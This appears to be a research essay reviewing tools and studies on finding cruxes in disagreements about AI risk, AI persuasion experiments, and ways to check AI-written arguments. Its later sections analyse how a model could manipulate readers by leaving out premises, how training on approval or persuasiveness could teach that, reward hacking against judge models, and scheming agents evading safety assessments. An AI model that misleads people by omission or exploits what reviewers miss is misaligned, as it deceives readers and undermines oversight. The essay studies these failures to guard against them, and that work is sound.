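A few people have built tools that use language models to find cruxes for users. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* introduced a bot that acted as a facilitator for two people on Slack or Discord and drew on Tyre's pattern for facilitators. In the announcement's example, two colleagues disagree about adopting a code of conduct. One thinks an unenforced code will backfire, and the other thinks it will still improve the office culture. The bot would steer them towards the question of whether a code needs enforcement.

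Its makers warned that it was less useful for "deeply technical or highly abstract topics", which describes most arguments about alignment. They published no measure of how well it worked, and by July 2025 they had stopped maintaining it.

Weights & Biases' *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype extension to Talk to the City (T3C), a tool that groups and summarises comments from large numbers of participants. For each topic, a language model writes one statement intended to split the speakers as evenly as possible, then assigns each speaker to a side. The developers tried the prototype on up to ten manifestos about AI.

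One of the results was "The potential benefits of AI development outweigh its existential risks". The writers disagree about this statement, but it is more or less their conclusion, so nobody would change their conclusion because of it. The prompt asked for a statement that separates people, but a crux also has to support what they believe. Some of the other statements were near duplicates.

In one case, the prototype also put a writer on the wrong side. It said the researcher Katja Grace believes that work on making AI more capable is crucial for alignment, but her essay lists that view among other people's opinions, which it then discusses. Careful authors often quote their opponents, so models could make this kind of mistake often when reading the alignment literature. The language models behind the prototype are now old, and current ones would probably make it less often.

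### Writing out missing premises

Other researchers have automated the older task of completing enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. In *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024) prompted language models to write an argument as a claim, a reason, and a warrant, the often unstated rule that connects the reason to the claim.

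In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lists an argument's premises, including unstated ones, and translates them into formal logic. A program then tests whether the conclusion follows and removes any premise the conclusion doesn't need. Finally, a language model checks whether the result is faithful to the original argument and sends it back for revision if not.

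One demonstration uses the argument that if we allow contraception, we should allow abortion, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The system's first version of the argument relied on a general rule that covered anything with this effect. The check rejected the rule because it would also apply to celibacy, which the argument's author clearly didn't have in mind. The second version relies only on the claims that contraception and abortion are relevantly similar, and that if they are and we allow one, we should allow the other.

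The revised premises avoid attributing views to the author that the author may not hold, but they give little reason to accept the comparison. The argument "The model passed every safety test, so it is safe to release" can likewise be completed with either a broad premise or a narrow one. A program can confirm that the argument is valid with either premise, but it can't determine which one the speaker meant.

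Ryu and colleagues also found that models trained to reconstruct arguments did better on seven other tests of critical thinking. Practice at writing out premises therefore seems to improve critical thinking more generally, even when the premises aren't exactly the author's.

### Disputes without a market or an early answer

CruxBench's method of scoring cruxes requires a market on the main question and an answer within weeks, and most disputes about alignment have neither. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI would cause human extinction, so the market price would be a poor guide to what people believe. The most important assumptions also tend to be about how something works, such as whether a model's good behaviour would continue in a new situation, and these questions have no set date for an answer.

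Prediction markets could still work for narrower questions. For example, the METR question from the FRI study has a deadline, so a market on it could run now. Researchers could then see which smaller findings moved the price. This would show which findings bettors think are relevant to dangerous abilities, but not whether a sceptic like Blake would care about the result.

Reber and colleagues' method doesn't require a market, because it never uses the outcome of the event. It does require a conclusion that the runs can disagree about, and the researchers leave open how to apply it to open-ended work such as reports and plans. Many alignment disputes involve such a conclusion. For example, a model could estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 many times and then compare its reasoning across the estimates. This would produce a list of the model's cruxes, which might not be the ones that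 divide people.

To find those, a model would have to compare arguments that people wrote. The results on single forecasts suggest it should read Ruth's and Omar's memos together instead of summarising each separately, but Reber and colleagues did not test this on human writing. Ruth and Omar would still have to say whether the proposed crux would change their minds.

Judging objections carries over most directly to alignment arguments, since LMCA already includes arguments about AI risk. But its objections respond to stated positions, and the experts rate what is in the text, so an assumption that neither the position nor any objection mentions will not affect a model's score.

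Newer models have overtaken most of those in these studies. Opus 4.6, which scored highest on CruxBench, came out in February 2026. Epoch AI rates Opus 4.7, from April, slightly higher on its index of general capability, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 after that. The small GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 models that Reber and colleagues mainly used were well behind the best models even at the time. CruxBench scores had a correlation of 0.90 with general capability across the eight models, so current models would probably do better. Dai and colleagues can't test this with the same 293 questions, though, because the newer models may have learned the outcomes in training.

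## How an AI-written argument can exploit an unstated assumption, and what can check it

A language model that can find the assumption dividing Ruth and Omar can also exploit it. Suppose a company wants to release a new AI system that has passed its safety tests, and uses a language model to write Ruth a memo in favour of release. The model could write that the results are good evidence only if unsafe systems usually fail these tests, and suggest that she check this before approving the release.

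Alternatively, the memo could leave this out and describe a second set of clean test results. Ruth assumes that only 5% of unsafe systems would pass each set of tests, so the second set makes her almost certain that the system is safe. She has no reason to examine the 5% figure, because everything she reads seems to confirm her conclusion.

Someone who opposes the release could mislead Omar with a different memo, made up of true stories about systems that behaved well in testing and badly afterwards. Omar already thinks most unsafe systems would pass the tests, so he will probably take each story as typical. The stories show that this can happen, but not how often, because few people tell stories about an unsafe system that failed its tests and stayed in the lab. If Ruth and Omar each read only the memo meant for them, they will both become more confident without learning what they disagree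 about.

The same method can also make Ruth and Omar agree. A memo to Omar in favour of release could leave out the tests and argue that the system is too weak to do much harm. They would then both approve the release, but for different reasons.

A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with any of these memos. Leaving out a premise isn't always dishonest, but it is a problem when readers would want to check the premise if they noticed it and the writer benefits if they miss it.

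### How approval can teach a model to leave things out

A model can do this without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose a developer trains it to write memos that readers rate highly. If a memo includes reasons to doubt Ruth's 5%, she has more work to do and a less certain conclusion, so she may well rate it lower. If most readers do the same, training will favour memos that leave readers' assumptions alone, even if the model never identifies those assumptions.

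Selecting AI replies for persuasiveness could favour those that omit an inconvenient premise. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. The researchers measured the accuracy of what the chatbots said, which wouldn't reveal what they left out.

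AI-written research may have a similar problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 100 drafts. Twenty contain an arithmetic error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 20 rest on a false assumption that the reviewers share, which they catch 10% of the time. Review leaves two drafts with arithmetic errors and 18 with the false assumption, so the assumption's share of the flawed drafts rises from half to 90%. Training the model on the approved drafts would teach it to repeat the assumption.

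### Evidence from persuasion experiments

Researchers have tested parts of this mechanism. Costello and colleagues (2024) studied whether a chatbot could change people's minds by answering the reasons they gave. According to PsyPost's *Scientists trained AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories*, more than 2,000 people described a conspiracy theory they believed. About 60% of them then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that was given their theory and reasons and used facts to argue against it. The rest talked to a chatbot about something else. The conversations reduced belief in the theories by about 20%, according to Such Science's *New study finds that short dialogues with AI chatbots*.

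The arguments seem to matter more than who presents them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a later experiment with 955 people, in which the chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when the researchers described it as a human expert.

Chatbots can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories when arguing for them about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. People rated it more highly when it argued for a conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, but this instruction might do little about the memos to Ruth and Omar, which contain nothing inaccurate.

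In their 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi and colleagues tested whether knowing something about an opponent helps in persuading them. In online debates, 820 people argued with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between two people, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. An 82% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 64.5%. Without the information, the odds were only 21% higher, which could easily be due to chance.

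Hackenburg and colleagues found much less benefit from personalization in a far larger study. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. Others had extra training that also used details such as age and party. On average, personalization made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive, and no method added more than one point.

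Giving people a lot of information worked better. Models moved opinions by 10.6 points when told to emphasise facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be persuasive. This may not hold for every model, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that similar instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so.

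The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. It made fewer than 10 when given other instructions, of which 78% were accurate. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

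The three studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Costello and colleagues compared a tailored argument with no argument at all, so the 20% measures the effect of the whole conversation. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with human opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored AI arguments with untailored ones, and had enough participants to detect a small difference. People soon reveal their views even to an untailored chatbot by telling it when they disagree, so giving it that information in advance may not make it much more persuasive.

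None of these studies tested whether a model can exploit a hidden crux. Participants could only give the chatbot reasons they were aware of. Ruth, for example, would say that the system had passed every test, and would not mention her 5%. A model that inferred her assumption might persuade her more easily, but it might not need to infer it. By sending everyone a long list of clean test results, it would exploit the assumption in Ruth and everyone who shares it, without knowing anything about them. The small benefit from personalization is therefore not very reassuring.

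Models can also change opinions when nobody has told them to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals. It compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the proposals in small groups. The AI conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, which is encouraging. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same.

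One possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll have to answer others who disagree with them, while someone talking to a chatbot doesn't. Similarly, Ruth never has to answer Omar if they each read a separate memo. About half of the proposals were about chatbots, but none was about catastrophic risk from AI.

### Arguments about AI risk

There doesn't seem to be a controlled experiment on AI-written arguments about AI risk. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025) describes the closest thing, a chatbot that tries to work out what a person is missing about the danger and explain it in a way they will find intuitive. The chatbot is looking for the person's crux, but it does so to lead them to a conclusion its makers have already chosen.

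Samin reports 24 ratings of how much the chatbot's messages had helped, on a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 10, with "Completely changed my mind" at the top. The median was 5 and the average was 4.46. Without a comparison group, these ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone's view changed, and at least one person gave a zero because they already agreed. A commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, another version of the same post, was working on a similar chatbot but hadn't managed to make it curious about its users. It would probably need that curiosity to find out what they assume.

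Tests of human-written arguments about AI risk have found modest effects. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reported that readers' concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. A later AI Impacts survey, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, asked Americans before and after they read one of eleven arguments how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or something similar. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

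In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. Including or omitting counterarguments may therefore reverse an argument's average effect. But the answers were very noisy. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that only said AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people responded to it much as they did to the others.

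A talk at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had a larger effect. Nate Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, then took questions from a moderator who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 audience members before and after. The respondents' median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%, though the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

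The effect depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and this group's confidence rose the most. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may be less likely to notice when an argument relies on a disputed assumption about generalization or optimization, but the experts had probably already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a talk may feel some pressure to agree with the speaker.

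### Training a model to judge objections

Another model might be able to spot a weak argument when readers can't. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes an attempt to train one on LMCA, the collection of objections with expert ratings. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, rate each objection with a single digit without writing out any reasoning. Training moved its ratings closer to the experts'.

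They then looked at 100 objections that experts considered almost worthless, 58 written by language models and 42 by people. None of these were in the judge's training data. Before training, the judge gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to about 17 of the model-written objections (29%) and about 4 of the human ones (10%). After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Training also closed about half of the gap in overall performance between this judge and Claude Opus 4.8.

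The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning, which would be worrying for anyone who wants to use one model to check another. The researchers also offer a different explanation. Other judge models had helped choose which model-written objections went into LMCA, so the worthless ones that remained were partly those that tend to fool judges.

The figures for worthless objections come from only one of the five ways the researchers divided the data. The trained judge kept its advantage when they reworded the objections, so it hadn't simply memorised the wording. It might still have relied on superficial features that survive rewording. On Mandarin translations, training made the judge worse in two of the five divisions, possibly because the researchers stopped training too early.

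They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge if anyone trains a model to write arguments that this judge rates highly. The model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, just as it could learn to exploit Ruth's. The judge also can't help with an objection that nobody has thought of.

### Checks that involve both camps

One possible check is to have the same model write Ruth and Omar separate memos arguing for release, then compare the premises. If the memo to Ruth relies on test results and the memo to Omar relies on the system's limited abilities, someone should ask why only Ruth's memo uses the tests. Answering that question means considering how often unsafe systems pass the tests.

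This check can't detect a premise that both memos leave out. It can also raise false alarms, since honest writers choose different examples for different readers. There doesn't seem to be a published test of it, but one would be easy to run. Researchers could invent pairs of readers whose assumptions differ in known ways, have models write a memo to each reader, and count how often comparing the memos reveals the difference. A stricter rule would be to send Ruth and Omar the same memo, so that the writer has to persuade both with the same evidence.

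Another option is to ask each camp whether the argument states its position fairly. This should catch mistakes like the T3C prototype's claim that Katja Grace held a view she had only described. But people can approve a summary that leaves out their crux. Ruth and Omar could both approve the same summary of their reasoning without noticing that they assume different pass rates. The nearest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which each camp could list most of the other's best arguments but barely changed its forecasts.

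A reader can also ask what observation would change the conclusion. Ruth might answer that she would stop supporting release if she learned that unsafe systems often pass, which is what the memo left out. If she couldn't think of anything, that would suggest her conclusion didn't depend on the evidence she had cited. Her answer could easily be wrong, though, since concerned participants in the same study gave quite different answers to one such question when they spent longer on it.

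A model's answer is easier to test than Ruth's. Suppose its answer is that a failed test would change its recommendation. Researchers can put a failed test in its instructions and ask for a new memo. If the model still recommends release, the tests were probably not its real reason. But this method would not reveal the 5%, because a model that relied on that figure would still change its recommendation after a failed test.

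### Repeated drafts and consistency

Comparing many independent drafts, as Reber and colleagues did, can show which of a model's assumptions vary between drafts, but not those that every draft shares. An assumption the model learned in training will probably appear in every draft, and may also appear in drafts by other companies' models.

Consistency tests can find an assumption that never appears in the text. Suppose a model says, in separate conversations, that the system had a 50% chance of being safe before the tests and has a 95% chance now, and that a safe system would certainly pass. The assumed pass rate for unsafe systems, q, follows from its answers:

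0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × q) = 0.95, so q is about 5%

Someone can then ask the model how often an unsafe system would pass. If the answer is 40%, it contradicts the model's other answers, because a 40% pass rate would justify only 71% confidence that the system is safe. The test would also expose a model that relied on a 5% pass rate when writing to Ruth and 90% when writing to Omar.

Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD, a large set of tests like this, as part of their index of conceptual reasoning. It contains nearly 14,000 logical constraints of 18 types on a model's probabilities and preferences. The researchers checked and approved 567 of these by hand. Even the best models still score well below the estimated ceiling. Cooper and colleagues regard a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that people shouldn't trust its reasoning about those questions by default.

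Consistency is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is right. A model that always assumes 5% would pass every test even if the true figure were 90%. But the calculation would still show the 5%, so Omar could dispute it.

### Asking a second model

A second model could look for missing premises by estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be if the conclusion were false. For Ruth's memo, this is the chance that an unsafe system would pass. For Omar's, it is the chance of finding a few stories of concealed failure even if unsafe systems rarely passed. If developers had tested thousands of systems, that chance could be quite high, and the stories would be weaker evidence than they seem. Ryu and colleagues built a system for the related task of finding premises that an argument needs to be logically valid, but arguments like Ruth's and Omar's depend on probabilities.

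Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, argues that language models can help people in deep disagreements by pointing out that the sides are using different frameworks. The paper is philosophical and doesn't include an experiment.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that draws on double crux in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They collected 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In each of up to five rounds, each model read the other's argument, identified the crux and either kept its answer or switched. A weaker model then read the discussion and chose an answer. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary debates, in which neither model could switch sides.

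| What the weaker model saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models looked for cruxes | 62.1% |

The search for cruxes clearly beat debate on average, but the weaker model, which acted as judge, contributed very little. The two strong models reached a consensus at least 96% of the time, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues counted, the judge accepted 605 of 607 consensus answers. More than a third of the accepted answers must have been wrong, given how often the judge chose correctly overall. Always choosing the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored about 65%, although the judge didn't know which model was stronger.

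The method therefore mostly improves the answer the two models reach together, and does little to catch mistakes they agree on. In alignment arguments, two models could agree because they share an assumption, with no answer key to reveal the error. A somewhat more capable judge did slightly better with debates than with consensus, perhaps because it could learn from the disagreement.

The argument being checked can also influence the checker. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five models about 30 contested historical, political and religious topics, with and without a few short arguments for one side. In one version of the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 10% of the questions without the arguments and 43% with them. Arguments about unrelated topics had less effect, so the models seem to have responded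 to the arguments' content.

Most answers didn't change. The models were also all fairly small or old, so the strongest current models may be harder to sway. Even so, a checker that reads only Ruth's memo could agree with it without noticing what it leaves out. It would be safer to show the checker the case against release too, and to have it list the memo's assumptions before judging the conclusion.

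### Errors that may survive review

A leading plan for alignment research is to have AI agents do more and more of the work needed to align their successors. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

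The argument rests on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. Because people misjudge these tasks, they will approve some bad answers, and a model trained on their approval will learn to give such answers.

Humans make mistakes in these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Agents may make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as using a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

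The agents' work may also share hidden assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose that before considering the papers, there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming and a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. An agent that isn't scheming would produce a reassuring result in every paper. A scheming agent would have a 50% chance of producing one in each paper if the theory is right, but would always produce one if the theory is wrong.

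A reader who takes the theory for granted would conclude that the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Allowing for the possibility that the theory is wrong gives:

P(scheming) = (0.8 × (1/2)^10 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.8 × (1/2)^10 + 0.2) = 17%

More papers of the same kind would hardly help, because the answer can't fall below one in six. Each paper could be internally sound, but comparing them would reveal nothing because they all share the same theory.

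Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on later experiments to correct such errors, because someone might deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake. They see two main ways forward. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, which again depends on how models generalize. The other is to break hard judgements into easier ones, but existing methods can't recombine the answers well when those answers share assumptions.

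No one seems to have published a direct reply to this argument. Carlsmith was more hopeful about part of the problem in the earlier *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues would probably answer that someone still has to decide what the experiments imply about a more dangerous system.

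Recent results fit both views. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced ten kinds of alignment failure that researchers can already measure. It also warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that this success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find the errors with AI help. Researchers could compare the checks on AI-written arguments in the same way, by hiding a false assumption that all the papers share and seeing which checks reveal it.
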